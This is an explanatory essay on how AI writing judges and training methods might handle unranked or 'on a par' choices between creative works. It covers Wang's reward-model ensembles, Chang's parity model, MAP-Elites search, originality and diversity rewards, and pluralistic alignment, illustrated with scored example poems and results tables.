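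WritingPreferenceBench, LitBench and the two studies of the 90 poems do not include triples of this kind. The experiment by Messerli and Reuter that Raleigh cites is a precedent because it tested whether people's judgements in hard cases are transitive. It is unclear whether anyone has run a similar test on AI writing.

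## Methods that keep more than one best answer

A judge that leaves some pairs of poems unranked is of little use to a developer whose system can only pick winners. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang argues that current AI agents lack two abilities that people have. People can recognise when they neither prefer one of two options nor find them equal, and Wang calls agents' failure to do this the identification problem. The resolution problem is agents' failure to deliberate, as people often can, until they do prefer one.

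### Why an optimiser misses hard choices

Wang describes AI agents as optimisers, which choose whatever does best by the objectives their designers gave them. When there are several objectives, designers usually combine them in a weighted sum. For example, the planner in a self-driving car gives each path a single score that combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests, and Wang notes that nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks. Since a weighted sum always produces a ranking or a tie, the planner cannot represent two paths as unranked.

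The other common method is to list every undominated option. This avoids weights, but Wang points out that the list does not show which choices are hard. If one of the objectives is to eat cake, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both undominated, yet nobody finds the choice between them hard. If a program lists A, the musical poem, and C, the insightful one, the list is the same whether a reader finds them unranked, finds them equally good or plainly prefers one.

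Wang also rejects using the model's own probabilities to identify hard choices. A model may be equally likely to choose either of two options because the options are equal or because it lacks information, so an even split does not show that the choice is hard.

A chatbot can say that a choice is hard, and often explain why. Wang replies that it is predicting what a person would say and has no objectives of its own. This objection matters less for a writing assistant than for an AI that makes the decision itself, because a user choosing between two poems would be well served by an accurate prediction that most readers couldn't rank them. Wang accepts that a model could learn to make such predictions but doubts that developers could collect the data, partly because few people are used to distinguishing options they can't rank from equal ones.

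### A panel of reward models that must agree

Wang proposes solving the identification problem with an ensemble, a group of reward models whose outputs a program combines. Each model would give the objectives slightly different weights. If all the models favour the same option, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the agent reports a hard choice. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible ways of ranking things to the members of a jury.

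Suppose three reward models give music 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the weight. The last row of the table adds a judge that scores each poem by the lower of its two marks.

| Judge | A | A+ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent on music | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 50 per cent on music | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 60 per cent on music | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| The lower of the two marks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

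The three weighted models don't all rank A and C in the same order, so the choice between them is hard. They also differ on A+ and C, although all three rank A+ above A. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test, which no single reward model can do. A larger improvement would put A above C in all three models. If A's insight rose from 1 to 4, even the model that gives music the least weight would score A at 6, above C's 5.8. All three models also rank both A and C above B, which a list of undominated poems would not show.

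The design handles ties badly. Two poems can tie at both 40 and 60 per cent only if they have the same mark for music and the same mark for insight. If a critic considered two poems with different marks exactly equal, an ensemble of weighted sums would therefore report a hard choice between them.

If the fourth judge joins the panel, B no longer ranks below A and C, because this judge puts it above both. D, with 3 for each merit, also becomes unranked against A and C, but all four judges still put it below B. B now joins A+ and C as a maximal poem. Wang has in mind models that differ only in their weights, which would exclude this judge. But an editor who values balance could reasonably want it on the panel, and requiring the judges to agree does not determine which judges to include.

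The result also depends on the range of weights. If it ran from 30 to 70 per cent, the models at the two ends would rank the poems in opposite orders, C, B, A and A, B, C. B would then be unranked against both A and C, even though no model in the range would put it first. A developer who compares the poems in pairs would keep B, while one who keeps only the poems that some model ranks first would drop it. Wang describes models that disagree about the optimal choice, which suggests dropping B.

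Adding a judge to a panel that must be unanimous can make it split on more choices, never on fewer, so a panel that includes every taste will be split on nearly every choice. Suppose that marks for music and insight are independent and follow the same bell curve. Two models that give music 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, and insight the rest, will disagree about roughly one pair of works in eight. With weights of 30 and 70 per cent, they will disagree about roughly one pair in four. Choosing the range of weights is a judgement about value, but it requires less precision than choosing a single weight.

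A developer might try to build the panel with less effort by training several reward models on the same human judgements and looking for disagreement. Some of that disagreement would be estimation error, which more data would reduce. Wang wants each member to have precise weights that are permissible in their own right, so the members would still disagree however much data there was. For the same reason, Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, which assumes that there are correct weights and protects against not knowing them. One common form picks the option with the best worst-case score. It would choose E, the earlier compromise with 4.9 for both merits, over A and C, and its output would not show that the choice was hard.

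Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual exploration and has not tested it. It would probably be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. It also doesn't determine what to do with a hard choice once it finds one.

### Asking a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par. In a passage that Wang quotes, she says that a machine should then "halt its processing and await human input". People are already "in the loop" of some automated decisions, for example when a weapon can't fire until someone authorises it, but Chang wants to involve them at a different point.

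Ruth Chang rules out letting the machine toss a coin when options are on a par, because she thinks that relation never permits a random choice, though there may be an outside reason for one, such as saving time. She thinks a random choice is always permitted if the options are incomparable, or if it is uncertain or indeterminate which is better. According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), she calls her proposal "the parity model of AI". Besides finding one option better, worse or equally good, an AI would have a fourth possible output, which hands the decision to a person.

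In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer objects that if AI goes wrong only in hard cases, its decisions will be fine in all the others. Chang replies with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these need be a bad choice, but a child who always obeys never decides what sort of person to be. The example has some force for creative work, because a program that always prints poem A when A and C are on a par makes the same decision for every reader, even though it never gives anyone a bad poem.

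Chang also argues that we would change the structure of AI models if they had no way of representing equality, and that we should do the same for parity, however difficult that is. But a reward model that outputs numbers with many decimal places almost never gives two different texts the same score, and developers have not treated this as a serious defect. They could reasonably ask how much harm it does to leave out parity before they rebuild their models.

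In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Bryce Goodman had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from Chang's theory, that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. Machine learning has to score results with a single number, which cannot fully represent a person's values if some options are on a par. Goodman infers that a machine can't learn those values just by watching what people choose, since part of what they value comes from commitments they make as they choose.

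Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. One definition of fairness requires the algorithm's probability estimates to be equally trustworthy for both sexes, while others compare the two groups' average scores. Researchers have proved that these conditions usually conflict. Goodman concludes that certain definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it.

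Two criteria can conflict even when one option is plainly better overall, as Wang's cake example shows. So Goodman can't rely on the conflict between definitions of fairness alone, and also needs the claim that no definition is better for the purpose at hand. He supports this claim by calling fairness an "essentially contested" concept, one that people can reasonably go on disputing. But we would also expect reasonable dispute if one definition were better and it was hard to tell which.

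Wang agrees with Goodman and Chang that current agents can't identify hard choices, but objects to their reasoning. Goodman discusses only two kinds of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT, and Chang does not specify which kind of AI she means. Both define hard choices by the reasons a person has for acting, although no existing AI responds to reasons. Wang also asks why machines should have to recognise hard choices, when people have let ordinary computer programs make decisions for decades without requiring this. A self-driving car that returned control to its driver at every hard choice would be dangerous and pointless.

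Wang's ensemble weakens Goodman's claim of a hard limit, because it shows how a system built from scalar rewards could detect that two options are unranked. To resolve a hard choice, however, Wang thinks an agent must deliberate its way to a preference, as Sartre's student might decide to fight and become a different person in doing so. Tossing a coin or applying fixed weights would select an option without resolving the choice. Relying on expert opinion rather than a proof, Wang says that no known AI can revise its own objectives in this way, and is unsure that anyone should build one that can. Such an agent might change its objectives for the worse, and people may want to keep some decisions for themselves. But if an AI should ever be accountable for a choice, it may need a better basis for that choice than chance.

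A program can still help with poems, because the choice is rarely urgent and the program can usually consult the person who asked. Wang thinks picking arbitrarily is fine for small choices, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, and few readers would want a machine to remake itself before choosing between A and C.

### Searching for a whole collection

Instead of looking for one winner and stopping when there isn't one, a program can look for a varied set of good works from the start. Researchers call this quality-diversity search. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). As *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) explains, the user chooses the dimensions along which solutions should vary, and the algorithm looks for the best solution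 at each point. *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the steps, which for poems would be roughly these:

1. Choose the dimensions, such as tone and length, and divide them into a grid of cells.
2. Generate some poems at random and put each in the cell that matches its tone and length.
3. Pick poems from the grid at random and alter them, or combine parts of two.
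4. Score each new poem for quality and find its cell.
5. Keep the new poem if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the poem already there, which it then replaces.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

A short mournful poem and a long cheerful one belong to different cells, so a small difference in score can't eliminate either. The method uses a single score to choose between poems in the same cell.

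The five poems show how this differs from a weighted sum. Suppose a poem's quality is the total of its two marks, and the grid has three cells, for poems with much more music than insight, about as much of each, or much more insight than music. The algorithm replaces A with A+ in the musical cell, keeps B rather than D in the balanced cell, and keeps C, the only poem in the insightful cell. These three are exactly the maximal poems under the cautious rule, including the one that no weighted sum would put first.

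This match is partly luck. If a poem with 9 for both merits turned up, it would replace B but leave A+ and C in place, although it is better than both. A cell can also hold a very bad poem because nothing better has been found for it, while the second-best poem in a crowded cell is discarded however good it is. The grid shows what is possible in each region, but someone still has to decide which regions are worth having.

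According to *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023), researchers originally used quality-diversity search to avoid the dead ends that a search can reach by following its score, and later realised that a map of varied designs could also help people to be creative. Such a search may keep a weak draft that later leads to something better than any revision of the current favourite. In robotics, the collection can also supply other ways of moving when a robot's usual one no longer works.

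Picking parents uniformly at random works surprisingly well, according to the survey *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020). But random changes that ignore the score make progress slow when there are many things to vary, as there are in a poem. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2024), Herbie Bradley and colleagues adapted the approach to writing, using language models both to write the variations and to judge them. The score within each cell then has all the weaknesses of AI judges, but a judge's preference for, say, cheerful poems can no longer empty the cells for mournful ones.

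### Rewards for originality and variety

MAP-Elites leaves the writing model as it was and builds a collection around it. Other researchers change the training reward so that the model itself writes less predictably. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, propose a score called CoVO, which combines value and originality. For a request z and an output x, it is

score = λ_v log p(z | x) − λ_o log p(x | z).

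The first term is high if someone could guess the request from the output, as they could guess "write a sonnet about grief" from a sonnet about grief. The second is high if the model was unlikely to produce that output. The researchers set both weights to 1, so the score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Here are three invented outputs:

| Output | Chance of guessing the request from it | Chance of the model writing it | Ratio |
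|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional poem | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Unusual poem | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| Near-gibberish | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 |

The unusual poem scores highest, as intended, but the gibberish scores higher than the conventional poem. The gibberish would come first if the model were ten times less likely to write it. Equal weights make halving the chance of an output count exactly as much as doubling the chance of guessing the request, a rate with no basis in poetry. In practice, Franceschelli and Musolesi average over word fragments and compare each fragment with the most likely alternative, which makes the two terms easier to balance. They still found some meaningless text and some outputs that just repeated the request. Keeping both terms and adding a KL penalty mostly prevented these problems.

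The method was tested on NoveltyBench, a benchmark in which a model gives ten answers to each of 100 prompts. The novelty score is the number of answers that differ in substance. The quality score is the sum of a reward model's ratings, with repeated answers counted as zero.

| Model | Novelty | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 4.31 | 3.90 |
| with CoVO | 8.71 | 3.89 |
| with CoVO and a KL penalty | 7.13 | 4.88 |
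| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 3.62 | 3.51 |
| with CoVO | 4.52 | 3.91 |
| with CoVO and a KL penalty | 4.31 | 3.85 |

Llama's number of distinct answers doubled while its quality score stayed the same, but this result makes the method look better than it is. Each extra distinct answer adds to the quality score, so an unchanged score means the typical distinct answer was rated lower. The version with a KL penalty looks better because the number of distinct answers and the quality score both clearly rose.

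The results for poetry were mixed. When Llama 3 8B wrote poems from the prompts used in training, the longest passage it copied from a collection of about 84,000 older poems fell from 149 word fragments to eight. Its score for following the line pattern of the requested form also fell, from 0.36 to 0.08. With the KL penalty, the longest copied passage was 16 fragments and the line score was 0.30. Nobody has yet checked whether readers find the outputs more creative, a question Franceschelli and Musolesi leave to later work.

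*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) splits creativity into diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. It modifies direct preference optimisation so that the scores of the preferred response in each pair on these four measures affect the training, and each measure has its own "injection weight". By combining the measures differently, a developer can train one model to write more surprising work and another to write more polished work. If users know which model they are getting, this is an honest way to treat merits that have no agreed relative weights.

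### Rewarding a group of responses

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) reward each response partly for how much it differs from other responses to the same prompt. A judge model compares the responses in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. A response that wins both times gets a positive reward, reduced if the response is long, and the losing response gets a negative one. If the two verdicts conflict, the method counts a tie and drops both responses from that round of training. It then adds λ times a diversity score to each remaining response's reward. The score runs from 0 for the response closest to the average meaning of its group to 1 for the one furthest from it.

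For unranked pairs, dropping ties is better than recording the two poems as equal. If the judge picks whichever of A and C it sees first, the comparison is dropped and neither poem gains or loses from it. But both miss their diversity reward for that round, so the model learns nothing from the pair that best shows how two good poems can differ.

The researchers tested the method on role-playing, where a chatbot answers in character. They grouped responses by meaning and counted the groups. The table includes GRPO, a standard training method that compares each response's reward with the average for responses to the same prompt.

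| Model | Before this training | GRPO | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |

Cao and colleagues report about 30 per cent more groups than GRPO on average, but only 15 per cent more for the largest model, where the method recovers less than a quarter of the variety that GRPO removes. When the researchers left out the diversity reward, the number of groups fell to 1.84. When they replaced the pairwise comparisons with ordinary scores, the number rose to 7.67, but the rating for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22. The diversity reward also lowered a measure of general response quality, from 2.81 without it to 2.60 in the full method.

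### Three kinds of pluralism

The rewards above treat variety as good in itself. Work on pluralistic alignment starts from the people an AI serves, who want different things. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can respond to this:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political opinions that the public finds acceptable.
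- A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a certain population would.

Suppose again that 60 per cent of readers want a cheerful poem and 40 per cent a mournful one. An Overton pluralistic writer would show both, a steerable one would write whichever kind the reader named, and a distributional one would write a cheerful poem six times out of ten. If each reader sees only one poem, matching the split satisfies fewer readers than always writing a cheerful one. Matching a population makes more sense if the aim is to simulate its opinions, or if many people will see many of the outputs. Sorensen and colleagues also reported evidence that standard alignment training can move models' answers further from the distribution of human answers, as we would expect if reward training exaggerates majorities.

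None of the three requires the model to detect an unranked pair. An Overton pluralistic writer can show both A and C whether readers disagree about them or can't rank them, which helps when nobody knows why people's choices differ. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, much as someone has to decide which judges to admit to the ensemble. The writer must also keep the answers separate, because a single poem that tries to be both cheerful and mournful is a compromise like poem M, which was tolerable at weddings and funerals but best at neither.

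### A single best set

A sceptic may say that these methods only move the problem from individual poems to sets of poems. If a developer scores each set with a single number that combines quality and variety, every two sets are ranked or tied, and with finitely many sets at least one must be best.

The objection is easy to check with pairs chosen from the five poems. Let a pair's quality be the average of its poems' scores at equal weights, and let its variety be the gap between their music marks plus the gap between their insight marks.

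| Pair | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 5.25 | 1 |
| A+ and C | 5.25 | 15 |
| A and C | 5 | 16 |
| A+ and B | 4.75 | 7 |
| B and C | 4.5 | 8 |

Suppose the developer adds λ points for each point of variety. The best pair is A+ and C if λ is between 0 and 0.25, and A and C if λ is above 0.25. In the second case, the program would show readers A instead of A+, a plainly better poem, because A is slightly less like C. The existing methods also set a rate at which variety can make up for lower quality. In Cao and colleagues' method, if a win adds as much reward as a loss subtracts, a large enough λ gives the most unusual loser a higher reward than the most typical winner. Researchers often compare MAP-Elites grids by adding up the scores in all the cells, which makes filling an empty cell with a poem that scores 2 count as much as improving another poem from 7 to 9.

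The developer can avoid some of these results by removing every poem that is worse than another available poem before considering variety. This leaves A+, B and C. Of the three possible pairs, A+ and C has the highest quality and the greatest variety, so the developer does not need λ. The developer does not need exact weights either, because A+ and C each beat B at every weight on music from 40 to 60 per cent. With more poems, there would usually be several undominated pairs, and the developer would again have to choose among them or state an exchange rate between quality and variety.

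Stating a rate of exchange between quality and variety, λ, is acceptable when the set of poems is a menu. The reader still chooses between the poems, so the score never has to rank A+ against C, and a slightly wrong λ does little harm. Developers can measure the rate by asking readers whether they found a poem they wanted to keep. Two cheerful poems might suit 60 per cent of readers, while a cheerful poem and a somewhat weaker mournful one might suit nearly everybody. Such answers show how much quality is worth giving up for variety in a menu of that size, but they don't imply that one poem has more merit than another.

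The objection is much stronger if the total is meant to measure merit. Critics who can't rank two poems may be just as unable to rank two anthologies, even after one poem in one of them is improved. Adding novelty and quality scores to find the most creative model assumes that models can all be ranked on a single scale, as marking poems out of ten does for poems. Publishing both scores, as NoveltyBench does, would be more informative because readers could see which models are undominated.

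### What the user receives

For someone who just wants a poem, the methods differ in ways that have little to do with how the training works.

| Method | What the user receives | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's ensemble | One work if the models agree, otherwise a warning that the choice is hard | Which reward models to admit |
| Chang's proposal | One work, or a request to choose | When two works are on a par |
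| MAP-Elites | A grid of works | The dimensions, and the score within each cell |
| Originality and diversity rewards | One work per request, with more variation if the user asks again | The weight on each part of the reward |
| Overton pluralism | Several works | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | One work from the perspective the user names | The perspective, which the user must state |
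| Distributional pluralism | One work, drawn at the rates of some population | Which population to match |

A model trained for variety may still give each user only one poem, so users have to ask again to benefit from the variety. Prompting for a list, as in verbalized sampling, gets several poems at once even from an ordinary model, and the list is more useful if the model was trained for variety.

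Asking the user what the work is for is often better than either, as it was with the wedding and funeral poems. If answering a question annoys the user as much as losing one point, asking is worthwhile unless one of the occasions is more than about 86 per cent likely, in which case guessing loses less than a point on average. Showing both W and F also guarantees a suitable poem, as long as the user doesn't mind reading a second one. With ten possible occasions, the user would have to read ten poems, and answering a question would be much quicker.

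Further questions stop helping once the purpose is clear. A couple may have told the program everything about their wedding and still be unable to rank a moving poem against a funny one. The program could ask them for exact weights on emotion and humour, but they could only invent them. If it shows them both poems instead, they can choose either, or read both to a friend and see how the friend reacts.
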